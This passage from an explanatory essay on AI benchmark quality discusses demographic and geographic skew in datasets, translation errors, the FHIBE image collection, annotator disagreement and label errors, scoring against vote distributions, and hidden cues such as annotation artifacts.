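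They first read the 30 papers that introduced these benchmarks. Two people coded each paper, and they agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). No paper listed better representation of society among its reasons for making the benchmark. Two thirds used the words "diverse" or "diversity", but to describe topics, question types or vocabulary. Three papers flagged social bias in their data. The GPQA paper, which introduced a set of graduate-level science questions, reported that its question writers tended to call scientists "he".

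Of the 29 papers that involved annotators, 17 gave no demographic details about them, and Kraft and colleagues found none that reported age, gender or ethnicity. Four named a country or region, which was always the United States, Canada or North America. Half of the benchmarks used workers from Mechanical Turk. All but one of the 30 benchmarks were in English only, but just 12 papers stated the language.

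Kraft and colleagues then analysed the questions and answers in 20 of the datasets using Wikidata, a free database of facts about the people, places and things that have Wikipedia articles. BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, links the question "Did the Queen have any brothers or sisters?" to the Wikipedia article on Elizabeth II. A program can follow the link to Wikidata and retrieve her gender, occupation, religion and country. For datasets without such links, the team used entity linking, in which a program works out which Wikidata entry a name refers to.

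Men outnumbered women by a wide margin in all the benchmarks built from Wikipedia. One, DROP, draws its passages from history articles and summaries of American football games. The ratios were most even in WinoGrande and HellaSwag, two tests of common sense. In CommonsenseQA, another common-sense test, 179 questions contained "he", "man" or "his", and 49 contained "she", "woman", "her" or "hers", mostly in questions where gender made no difference to the answer. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 datasets with enough data. Most of the places named were in North America and Western Europe. The United States accounted for 56% of the location names in BoolQ and 31% in StrategyQA, and the United Kingdom came second in both, with 9% and 15%.

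The method works best where the items already have Wikipedia links, as BoolQ's do. It is less convincing for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems mostly about invented children and shoppers with ordinary first names. The program linked them to 480 real people, with several kinds of athlete among the men's most common occupations, but it probably mistook some of the invented characters for famous people. The method also misses any question that names nobody. MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, yielded fewer than 100 entries, nearly all of them things like cell types, so the team had to leave it out.

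Kraft and colleagues suspect that a lack of diversity among the creators contributes to the skew, but they could not test this because so few papers describe the annotators. The choice of source is a simpler explanation for some of the skew. Wikipedia has many more articles about men than about women, so a benchmark could match Wikipedia exactly and still contain a far larger share of men than the world does.

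### How large the bias is

As with the Pittsburgh driving data, the size of BoolQ's bias depends on the reference population. One way to express it is to divide the American share of the dataset, 56%, by the American share of that population. A ratio of 1 means no skew. The table does this for BoolQ with three reference populations, using round figures. The United States has about 340 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, 300 million of its 1.5 billion English speakers, and 240 million of its 390 million native English speakers. (Estimates of the last two vary.)

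| Reference population | American share | BoolQ's share divided by it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world | 4% | 14 | +52 points |
| Everyone who speaks English | 20% | 2.8 | +36 points |
| Native speakers of English | 62% | 0.9 | −6 points |

Whether BoolQ has too many American places depends on the population it is compared with. Kraft and colleagues found 1,850 location names in the dataset, of which an estimated 1,040 are American. That is 14 times the roughly 74 that would match the US share of the world's population, but slightly fewer than the roughly 1,150 that would match its share of native English speakers.

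The choice of reference should follow from the dataset's purpose. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) recommends judging a dataset against a stated purpose and target population, and never calling it representative in general. If a company wants to know how well its assistant will answer English questions from Lagos, Manila and Leeds, the second row is the most relevant reference, and BoolQ is heavily skewed relative to it. If the company sells only to Americans, even 56% may be too low. The third row would be hard to defend for any product that people also use in their second language.

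None of the three ratios is quite the right measure, however, because they compare the places questions are about with where people live, and someone in Nairobi may well ask about an American film. BoolQ's questions came from Google searches, so one could argue that they should be compared with whatever people search for in English. That would be a good standard for a search engine, but only Google has the data to apply it.

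### Whether skewed coverage changes the ranking

A quiz about the United States will still rank AI systems correctly if the ones that know most about that country also know most about everywhere else. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, checked whether this holds for MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Developers often machine-translate MMLU to test their models in other languages.

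The team recruited 200 annotators and gave them 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all. At least three people read each question and decided whether answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. If half or more of them thought so, the team classed the question as culturally sensitive. This applied to 28% of the sample. The share was 68% in the humanities but only about 3% in science and mathematics. All the sampled questions in one subject, Moral Scenarios, counted as sensitive, since the instructions ask about moral standards in the US. (Because the team took 50 questions from every subject, large or small, the 28% is an average over subjects and may differ from the share in the whole exam.)

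Among the sensitive questions that concerned a single region, 84.9% were about North America (64.5%) or Europe (20.4%). Of the questions that required knowledge of one culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and most of those were about the United States.

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models from 2024 in each language, both on the whole sample and on each part of it. The ranking on questions without cultural content differed little from the ranking on the whole sample, with an average of 3.4 rank changes per language, compared with 5.7 on the culturally sensitive questions. The team concludes that cultural content distorts rankings.

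The study shows that models rank differently on the culturally sensitive questions than on the others, but it doesn't establish how much of the difference is due to culture. The questions without cultural content make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them was bound to resemble the overall one. The sensitive questions are fewer, which makes their ranking noisier, and they come from different subjects: more than half are from the humanities, while 45% of the others are from science and mathematics. A model that is good at history and bad at physics would move up on the sensitive questions even if it were no better than other models at questions about America. The choice of subjects also affected the average scores. Models scored higher on the sensitive questions in the full sample, but lower in a smaller version with equal numbers of both kinds.

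To address this, the team published MMLU in 42 languages, using human translations for some and machine translations for others, and recommended reporting scores on the two kinds of question separately. Readers can then see whether a model's score depends on American law and history. But translating a question about American history into Swahili doesn't change its subject, so testing what a model knows about Kenya requires different questions.

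### Translated tests

Translation can also spoil questions that worked in English. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues examined 12 benchmarks for Icelandic, most from two public leaderboards. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, read a random sample of up to 250 items from each benchmark and marked each item valid, flawed or severely flawed.

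None of the sampled items from the machine-translated HellaSwag were valid. In the machine-translated MMLU, fewer than one in ten were valid, though that sample had only 28 items. WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted to Iceland, did much better, and its sample contained no severely flawed items.

Some of the errors make a question impossible to answer sensibly. One machine translation replaced Louis Pasteur with "Louis Guðmundsson", presumably because someone had told the program to use Icelandic names. Another item consisted of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. A claim of human translation doesn't guarantee quality either. The paper on Belebele, a reading test, reported that all the translators were fluent experts, but in the Icelandic version the correct answer to a question about countries was the word for turkey, the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect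 that some of the translators secretly used machine translation.

How a test is translated can matter as much as which program translates it. The two leaderboards used different Icelandic versions of ARC, a set of American school science questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, produced both versions, but the researchers judged 20% of the items valid in one and 55% in the other. A newer model would probably make fewer language mistakes, but the test would still include American content, such as a question about why Nevada gets so little rain.

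The researchers knew which benchmarks came from a machine, which may have made them stricter, and they agreed poorly with one another on three of the 12. They also didn't measure whether the flaws changed any model's rank. If a fifth of the items are nonsense, all systems may lose points on them equally, and the ranking could stay the same. The scores would still be too low, and a developer who used them to guide training might make a model better at handling bad Icelandic.

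### Repair by new collection

Filtering, relabelling and translating all work on existing items, so a team has to collect new data to add missing people and places. Sony collected new photographs of people for this purpose. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dataset, FHIBE, which contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Developers can use it to test face recognition, person detection and several other tasks.

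Sony's team used companies that recruit people online to find participants, who sent in photographs of themselves and signed consent forms explaining how others would use the pictures. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and the team promises to replace their images as far as it can if they do. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage for the time involved. Participants described their own pronouns, ancestry and appearance, so nobody had to guess these from a picture, as Yang's workers did. The team used an image-generating program to paint over bystanders and number plates, then checked every image by hand.

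About 45% of FHIBE's images come from Africa, 41% from Asia and Oceania, 6% from North America and 4% from Europe. In COCO, an older and widely used image dataset, an estimated 48% come from North America and 3% from Africa. Africa is overrepresented in FHIBE, since it has a little under a fifth of the world's people, but this makes sense in a test meant to find failures that older datasets missed. But only 0.3% of the images come from low-income countries. Participants also had to pass a short English test to ensure they could understand the forms, which made their consent better informed but excluded anyone who knew no English.

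Across the tasks, models most often did best on people who were young, had lighter skin or had Asian ancestry, and worst on people who were older, had darker skin or had African ancestry. There were many exceptions. One face detector did worst on a group of men with African ancestry, while another did worst on a group of men with European ancestry.

The detailed descriptions helped the team look for causes. Face-verification models, which decide whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she". The team traced this to hairstyles, which varied more within that group. A developer could respond by making the model less sensitive to hair, without collecting more pictures of women. Models were also better at detecting people with darker skin in FHIBE, but people with lighter skin in FACET, an older dataset. When the team compared one model's results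 on only the FHIBE images that showed most of the body, it found no significant difference between skin tones. People's poses and the objects in front of them may therefore explain much of the apparent effect of skin colour.

These results come from the team that made FHIBE, and the dataset has limits. People who send in pictures of themselves tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. FHIBE is less visually varied than datasets taken from the web, and models scored higher on it in many tasks, so a good score may overstate how well a system handles a crowded street. Dividing people by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone at once produces 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. The team's main comparisons included only groups of at least ten people, so many of these combinations remain untested.

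Fair payment also attracted fraud, because the recruiting companies offered more money for people who were hard to find, such as older people, and this gave others a reason to send in pictures of strangers. The team removed 3,848 suspicious images. It then searched online by hand for 400 of the remaining people and found pictures of 14, which suggests that about 3.5% of the remaining people were also doubtful. The removals changed the dataset's coverage, since the people in the suspicious images were more often old, light-skinned, or of European, American or Oceanian ancestry.

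### What a representative test should contain

FHIBE's makers had to decide what kind of coverage to aim for, and calls for "representative" data seldom specify this. Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues point out in *Representation in AI Evaluations* (2023) that the word has many meanings. In statistics, a representative sample usually has the same proportions as the population. A parliament may represent people's interests or their identities. Some researchers use the word to mean that a test resembles the real world. Bergman and colleagues examined 32 papers about new datasets and benchmarks from a leading 2022 conference and found only three whose researchers had explicitly considered groups of people when building the data.

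Bergman and colleagues imagine a program that detects hate speech in Portuguese and has to work wherever people speak the language. A random sample of posts would be mostly Brazilian, because Brazil has the most speakers, so a program could score well while failing in Mozambique or Angola. Equal numbers from each country would help, but they could still miss a lot. If people in Portugal used ten times as many different hateful expressions as people in Brazil, a thorough test would need about ten times as many examples from Portugal, despite its much smaller population.

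This gives a third target besides proportional and equal shares, which is to cover the variety that matters for the task within every group the system will affect. Bergman and colleagues call it subject-domain representation. It is the most useful target for finding failures. Giving extra weight to a few examples from a small group is a poor repair because it adds no variety. If a test has ten posts from Mozambique and counts each one ten times, it still covers only the Mozambican speech in those ten posts.

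The target is also the hardest to meet, because someone has to know how hate speech differs between Lisbon and Luanda before the test is written. A general-purpose chatbot also has no definite list of uses to cover, an objection Raji and colleagues raised against general benchmarks. Bergman and colleagues therefore want benchmark makers to state which domain they have chosen, though this doesn't tell them how to choose.

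### Risks to the people included

Better coverage is not always good for the people it adds. Bergman and colleagues note that a community may not want to be in a dataset, and that recording some traits can put people in danger. Their example is face recognition, where the user may be a police officer and the person in the picture has no say. More pictures of a minority would make it easier to discover that a system misidentifies its members, but they could also help a developer build a system that tracks those members more reliably. Xiang and colleagues mention a related worry about "hypervisibility", which arises when developers respond to every error by collecting more data about groups that already receive too much scrutiny.

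FHIBE's makers asked for pronouns instead of gender identity, because people use pronouns in public anyway. They published figures on disability and pregnancy only as totals, and they forbid users to try to identify anyone. These measures reduce the danger to the people who took part. But consent from 1,981 people cannot settle whether a wider group should become easier to recognise, because that group also includes people who refused or were never asked. Withdrawal also has limits, since copies of other datasets kept circulating after their owners retracted them.

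This risk applies mainly to items that contain faces, voices, medical records or private messages. A question about the capital of Mozambique or a photograph of a Japanese street sign exposes nobody, so the risk does not justify leaving Africa out of a general-knowledge quiz.

### Cost and law

For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had tried to build fair datasets of images or text. Sony paid for the study, and half of its eight authors also worked on FHIBE. Most interviewees were in North America or Europe, so teams elsewhere may face different difficulties.

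Curators cited cost at every stage. One struggled to find medical experts to label X-rays and similar images, even at 75 or 100 dollars an hour. Another wanted pictures from under-represented countries but would have had to supply people there with smartphones. A third found plenty of images from India, Japan and the United States, but few from Africa or the Middle East. Seeking more variety of one kind could also mean getting less of another. "Once you clamp on one, the other one goes away," said a curator who had tried to cover races, places and times of day.

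Legal restrictions can hinder even a well-funded team. One curator made a medical dataset and then learned that French privacy law did not allow its release. Another spent two years downloading data by hand because the owners did not permit automatic collection. In some countries, asking annotators about parts of their private lives may be illegal, which makes it hard to check whether they are a varied group. Some curators avoided copyright problems by storing only the web addresses of images, but links later broke, and the missing images could leave an initially balanced dataset unbalanced.

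Sony's team paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images for FHIBE and kept 10,318 of them, or roughly $30 per published image. Checking, legal work and a data platform cost about $450,000 more, and 25 staff worked at least part-time over two to three years. At $30 an image, a collection the size of ImageNet would cost more than $400 million before any checking. But a benchmark can be far smaller than a training set, and some of the curators Zhao and colleagues interviewed had turned to making test sets for that reason.

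## Whose judgement the answer labels record

A benchmark can draw its items from every country and still have labels that record the opinions of a few people in one country. This hardly matters for arithmetic, but benchmark makers also label comments as toxic, replies as sarcastic and behaviour as acceptable, and those labels depend partly on who gives them.

Benchmark makers usually write instructions, such as a definition of hate speech with examples. They then recruit annotators, often through an online marketplace or a company that supplies workers. According to *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), most researchers ask one to five people about each item. If the answers differ, the makers normally use the majority answer as the label, and they often leave the individual votes out of the published dataset.

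Kraft and colleagues found that most benchmark papers give no demographic details about annotators, so outsiders can seldom check who chose the labels. Some of the dataset curators whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed didn't know either, because the companies they had hired would not reveal who the workers were. Other curators wanted to keep annotators' disagreements in the data but expected reviewers to treat low agreement as a sign of poor quality.

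### Wrong labels

Some labels are mistakes. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They checked whether each question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether MMLU recorded that option as the answer. The rechecked questions are called MMLU-Redux. The team estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. In virology the figure was 57%. About a third of the virology questions had the wrong answer marked as correct, possibly because a program had misread the textbook quizzes they came from.

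Errors like these can change how models rank. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, ranked eighth of ten on virology but joint first once the team dropped the flawed questions. With only 43 questions left, however, a single answer separated first place from fifth.

Later studies differ on how much wrong labels affect rankings. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) tested 16 systems that turn questions into database queries. After the researchers corrected the labels, the systems moved five places on average, and some moved nine. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found much less movement among 103 image-recognition models on ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult pictures. Accepting corrected answers alongside the original ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%, but about 95% of model pairs stayed in the same order. Wrong labels probably distort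 rankings most where systems' scores are close. They can also hide real failures, because developers may blame the labels for a model's last few errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up items from fifteen benchmarks and found that the leading models of the time still failed some elementary mathematics problems.

Rechecking every item by hand is expensive, so researchers now use AI models to find suspicious ones. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran 114 models on about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. When an item's label is correct, stronger models match it more often than weaker ones. If they match it less often, the label may be wrong. Land and Bikel fitted a curve to each pattern and flagged the items that fit the second curve better. Of the 200 most suspicious items,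 95% had wrong labels. In one, the answer labelled as better said that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. Many of the errors came from older benchmarks, and the makers of newer ones had copied the labels without checking them.

Land and Bikel's 95% is less certain than it looks, because another AI model, GPT-5.4, decided which labels were wrong. A wrong label would also go undetected if all strong models made the same mistake. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of tests of which meaning a word has in a sentence, describes a safer procedure. Models flag suspicious labels, people review them independently, and a two-of-three rule fixed in advance settles the result. It also suggests reviewing a random sample of unflagged items, which would show how many errors the models miss.

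### Reasonable disagreement

Correcting a label only works if there is a right answer. In one dataset, four annotators rated how close in meaning "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" were, on a scale from −5 to 5. Their ratings were −3, −1, 4 and 5. No expert could say which of the four made a mistake. Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for such cases in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022).

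Annotators often disagree. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites a study of two datasets in which people compared chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of these disagreements.

Asking annotators for reasons can help separate error from variation. For the VariErr dataset, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label. The same four then judged whether each explanation supported its label. A label is probably an error if nobody can defend it afterwards, including the person who gave it.

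Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe another source of variation in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. An annotator may find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable but have to pick one, so two people who agree completely can give different labels. They recommend letting annotators tick every answer they find reasonable. Forcing a single answer also matters when developers choose a language model as a judge by how often it matches human labels. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the one the usual method selected performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for multiple reasonable answers.

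### Comparing labels with the answers of other groups

The annotators' backgrounds may also push the labels in a consistent direction. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, tried to measure this. The name refers to positionality, the social position and outlook from which people make judgements. Their method has four steps:

1. They took 300 items from each of two datasets, choosing items on which people seemed likely to disagree. Social Chemistry rates how acceptable everyday actions are, and DynaHate labels comments as hateful or not.
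2. Volunteers labelled the items again on LabintheWild, a website for online experiments. They received no money, but could see how their answers compared with those of AI systems and of people like themselves. They also reported their country, age, gender, education and so on.
3. The team averaged each group's answers to each item.
4. It then correlated these averages with the original labels. A correlation of 1 means that a group's ratings rise and fall exactly in step with the labels, and 0 means that there is no such relationship.

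1,096 people from 87 countries gave 16,299 answers. The table shows some of the results for Social Chemistry. It assigns people to the country where they had lived longest and groups those countries by culture.

| Group | Answers | Answers per item | Correlation with original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 28 | 0.76 |
| "Confucian" (East Asian) countries | 528 | 1.8 | 0.75 |
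| Protestant Europe | 706 | 2.4 | 0.65 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Native speakers of English | 7,338 | 24 | 0.76 |
| Native speakers of other languages | 2,157 | 7 | 0.62 |

DynaHate's labels had a correlation of 0.70 with the judgements of native English speakers and 0.46 with those of non-native speakers. Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets agree best with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. These groups resemble the original annotators, who were mostly white women from the United States for Social Chemistry and from Britain for DynaHate.

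The groups' different sizes make some of these comparisons unreliable. An average of 28 answers is much steadier than one person's answer, and steadier averages produce higher correlations. A standard formula suggests that a group with the same opinions as the English speakers, but only one answer per item, would score about 0.55 instead of 0.76. The small number of answers could therefore explain all of the low figure for African and Islamic countries and most of the gap for Latin America. The difference between native and non-native speakers of English is more convincing. With seven answers per item, the non-native speakers should have scored about 0.7 if their opinions were the same, but they scored 0.62. Some of that gap may come from reading the items in a second language.

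The East Asian result also doesn't fit a simple story of Western bias, since that group's correlation was almost as high as the English speakers', even with fewer than two answers per item. And correlation doesn't measure constant differences in ratings. If a group rated every action one point less acceptable than the original annotators did, its correlation with them would still be perfect.

### Annotators' beliefs

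Two people of the same age, sex and nationality can disagree about what is offensive. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues therefore asked annotators about their beliefs as well as their demographics. In their first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. Some were prejudiced against Black people, some were harmless posts in African American English, and some contained swearing. The annotators also filled in questionnaires about free speech, tradition, racism and other subjects.

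Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), as did conservatives (−0.44). Those who thought hate speech did serious harm rated the posts as more racist (0.53). Black annotators found these posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did, but the two groups' ratings of the posts in African American English did not differ significantly.

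The strongest correlation is partly due to overlap between the racism scale and the posts. The scale measures whether people deny racial inequality, and one of the posts said that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Somebody who agrees with that post is unlikely to call it racist. This is a problem for a benchmark because the label then records whether the annotators agreed with the post.

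In the second study, which was closer to ordinary practice, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six ratings for each post. Conservatives were more likely to rate posts in African American English as offensive or racist. Sap and colleagues also tested Perspective API, a widely used program that scores comments for toxicity. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators who held more racist beliefs than with those of other annotators (0.29 against 0.17), but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

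Replacing human annotators with AI models does not remove the problem. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), researchers had several language models label the same chatbot exchanges as safe or unsafe, and every pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of them. Earlier studies cited in that paper found that people disagree about safety more than models do, so a panel of models may make a question look more settled than it is. *STABLEVAL* (2026) cites research in which models often failed to reproduce the pattern of human disagreement, and *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) says that models match it only partly.

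### Scoring against the votes

Many of these researchers propose keeping all the votes. The label becomes a distribution, such as 60% "toxic" and 40% "not toxic", and a model scores well if its probabilities are close to those percentages.

Suppose six of ten annotators call a comment toxic. Model P gives "toxic" a probability of 0.9 and model Q gives it 0.6. Accuracy scores them the same because both favour the majority answer, but log loss distinguishes them. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to the recorded answer, so lower is better. If the label is "toxic", P's loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, and Q's is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. If we instead average the loss over all ten annotators' votes, P's loss is 0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 2.30, or 0.98, because P gave the other four annotators' answer a probability of only 0.1. Q's is lower, at 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.92, or 0.67.

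| Scoring rule (lower is better) | Model P | Model Q | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, majority label | 0.11 | 0.51 | P |
| Log loss, all votes | 0.98 | 0.67 | Q |
| Manhattan distance, all votes | 0.6 | 0 | Q |

Q matches the votes perfectly, yet its log loss is 0.67. On a comment where everyone agreed, a perfect match would score zero. Average log loss therefore depends on both how good the model is and how divided the annotators were. The Manhattan distance avoids this by adding up the gaps between the predicted and actual percentages, so a perfect match always scores zero. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) switched from log loss to distances of this kind for a competition on predicting human disagreement, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*.

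Fifteen teams entered, and the three best systems predicted how each annotator would vote and then added up the predictions. This worked less well on an irony dataset with 506 annotators, where only the winning team clearly beat a simple guess at individual votes. All the annotators in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether the systems could predict the votes of new annotators.

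### Limits of the remedy

Ten votes are a small sample. P is the better model in the example if more than about 77% of the relevant population would call the comment toxic. If the true figure is 80%, a random panel of ten will still make Q look better about one time in three. Such errors partly cancel out over many comments, but Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten votes per item were too few for many common metrics.

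The total cost can still be modest. In simulations for *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues could tell two models apart by at least one metric with 1,000 votes or fewer on every dataset they tried, though this nearly always took more than ten votes per item. Korn and Welty, who worked on the same project, advise spending the money on more items to match the majority opinion, or on more votes per item to match the range of opinion.

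A later simulation, in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. It accounted for the same people labelling many items and bringing their habits to all of them. For two metrics on a set of chatbot conversations, this raised the best number of votes per item from 40 to 100. A budget of 1,000 votes would then cover only ten conversations. Ten may be enough to detect a large difference, like the one in the simulation, where the worse model had 30% of its answers scrambled, but they can't cover the variety of things people say to chatbots.

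Dataset designers also choose who votes. Suppose 80% of one group and 30% of another would call a comment toxic. A panel with 60% of its members from the first group will split 60 to 40 on average, like the one in the example. If only 20% come from the first group, the split reverses and the majority label becomes "not toxic", although nobody's opinion has changed. Sap and colleagues note that some makers of hate-speech datasets have deliberately chosen liberal annotators. Xu and colleagues recommend defining the target population, recruiting by quota and weighting the answers, as survey researchers do. This makes the pool easier to defend, and a data statement can describe it, but someone still has to decide whether the targets of an insult should count for more than bystanders.

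Reporting a separate average for each group can lead to stereotyping, even though it may seem fairer. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict individual annotators' answers in five tasks. The models improved mainly by learning the habits of particular people, and learned little about how age, gender or similar traits relate to answers. The winners of Leonardelli and colleagues' competition likewise found that examples of an annotator's earlier answers helped a lot and demographics hardly at all, though another team found nationality and ethnicity useful. A benchmark that records a single opinion for all women will therefore misrepresent many of them.

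When a question has a right answer, a model should be scored against that answer rather than against the annotators' vote shares. If six of ten annotators think Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that is certain of Canberra should not lose points. The makers need to correct wrong labels before they count votes, which means deciding which questions are factual. That is easy for capitals but harder for a claim such as "this medicine is safe".

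*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) objects that matching people's opinions is not the same as making good decisions, even when opinions are the only standard available. A moderator has to delete the comment or leave it up. If the rule is to delete anything with a toxicity probability above 0.5, the moderator would delete the comment using either P or Q. With a cutoff of 0.7, the moderator would delete it using P and keep it using Q. As with missed cancers and false alarms, the right cutoff depends on how bad each error is, and nobody asked the annotators to judge that. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling but also publish the dissenting opinions. A benchmark's makers could similarly publish a single label for users who need one, along with the votes behind it.

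## Hidden cues in datasets: how they are detected and removed

A benchmark can have good coverage and correct labels and still allow systems to score well without the ability it is meant to test. In the quiz where the longest option was correct in 70 of 100 questions, option length was an unintentional hidden cue. Researchers usually call such patterns "spurious correlations" or "annotation artifacts". They are hard to notice one item at a time, because a long correct answer looks normal, so researchers look for them across many items, using statistics or programs too simple to have the ability being tested.

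### Guessing which dataset an image came from

One of the older methods is a game called "Name That Dataset". In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 images from each of 12 popular datasets and trained a simple program to guess which dataset a new image came from. The program was right 39% of the time, compared with the roughly 8% expected if all 12 datasets had been fair samples of the same visual world.

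Some of this was unsurprising, since some datasets contained mostly street scenes and others single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore tested the program on just the cars, cropped from images in five datasets, and it still matched 61% of them to the right dataset, against 20% by chance. Side views were especially common in one dataset and racing cars in another. These differences also affected systems trained on the data. Programs trained to find pictures of cars scored 53.4 out of 100 on average when tested on images from the same dataset as their training images, but 27.5 when tested on images from the others.

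Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, played the game with three much larger web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A neural network identified the source collection of 84.7% of new images, against 33% by chance. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse as many labelled examples as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He split one collection at random into three "datasets". The network did no better than chance on new images from these, as expected for datasets with no systematic differences.

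What the network was using is less clear. Liu and He suspected trivial traces, such as differences in image compression, so they retrained it on images with blurring, noise or altered colours. Its accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%, which they took as a sign that it relied on more than such traces. But *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) identified a trace that these changes do not remove. Researchers resize all images to the same dimensions before training, which leaves faint marks that depend on each image's original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave three trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures. The networks assigned 75–83% of them to DataComp when the textures were 100 pixels wide, a common size in that dataset, and about half to CC when they were 640 pixels wide, a common size in CC.

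Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure differences in content alone. They used a general vision model to describe each image as a list of numbers, and had a program sort the images into three groups without labels showing which collection each came from. The groups matched the collections for only 47% of images. Among the correctly matched images, CC's mostly showed people or indoor scenes, DataComp's showed products and logos, and YFCC's showed landscapes and streets.

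The 84.7% therefore probably overstates how much the three collections differ in content, but the 47% may understate it. A program that sorts images without preset criteria may separate people from landscapes but miss subtler differences between the collections.

The game also can't show which of two datasets is skewed. Torralba and Efros point out that this would require comparing them with the real visual world, which would itself have to be represented by a dataset. A difference between datasets helps a program predict labels only if it coincides with the labels. For example, if all the X-rays of sick patients came from one hospital and all those of healthy people from another, a program could score well by recognising the hospital.

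### Hiding part of each item

A partial-input test looks directly for cues to the labels. Researchers hide the part of each item that a system should need, then measure how well a program predicts the labels from the rest.

*Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes a 2021 test of this kind on Yale Faces B, a face-recognition dataset. The researchers kept only a 20-by-20-pixel patch of blank background from the corner of each photograph. A network still identified the person 87.8% of the time, against 3.6% by chance, perhaps because the lighting or camera settings varied slightly between people. The paper also cites a study in which networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays often relied on areas outside the lungs, sometimes including text on the image.

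The best-known test on text is by Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), who examined SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. SNLI's makers showed online workers a photo caption and asked them to write three new sentences: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A system receives the caption and one of these sentences, and must classify the sentence as one of the three kinds.

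A simple program chose the correct label 67% of the time using only the words and word pairs in the new sentence, even though nobody should be able to work out the label without the caption. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, the program scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

The program succeeded because the workers relied on habits. When they needed a false sentence, they often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For true sentences, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal". They made sentences that might be true longer by adding reasons and adjectives. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since they gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true sentence about two dogs running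 through a field.

Gururangan and colleagues then called the test items that the program got right "easy" and the others "hard", and ran three leading systems of the time on both. The best of them scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Some of this gap may exist because items that a simple program gets wrong are also harder in other ways. The three systems ranked in the same order on both sets, so the cues seem to have raised all three scores without changing the ranking.

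Datasets other than SNLI also contain hidden cues. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study of ten natural language inference datasets. In six of them, a program given only the second sentence of each pair was more accurate than one that always chose the most common label.

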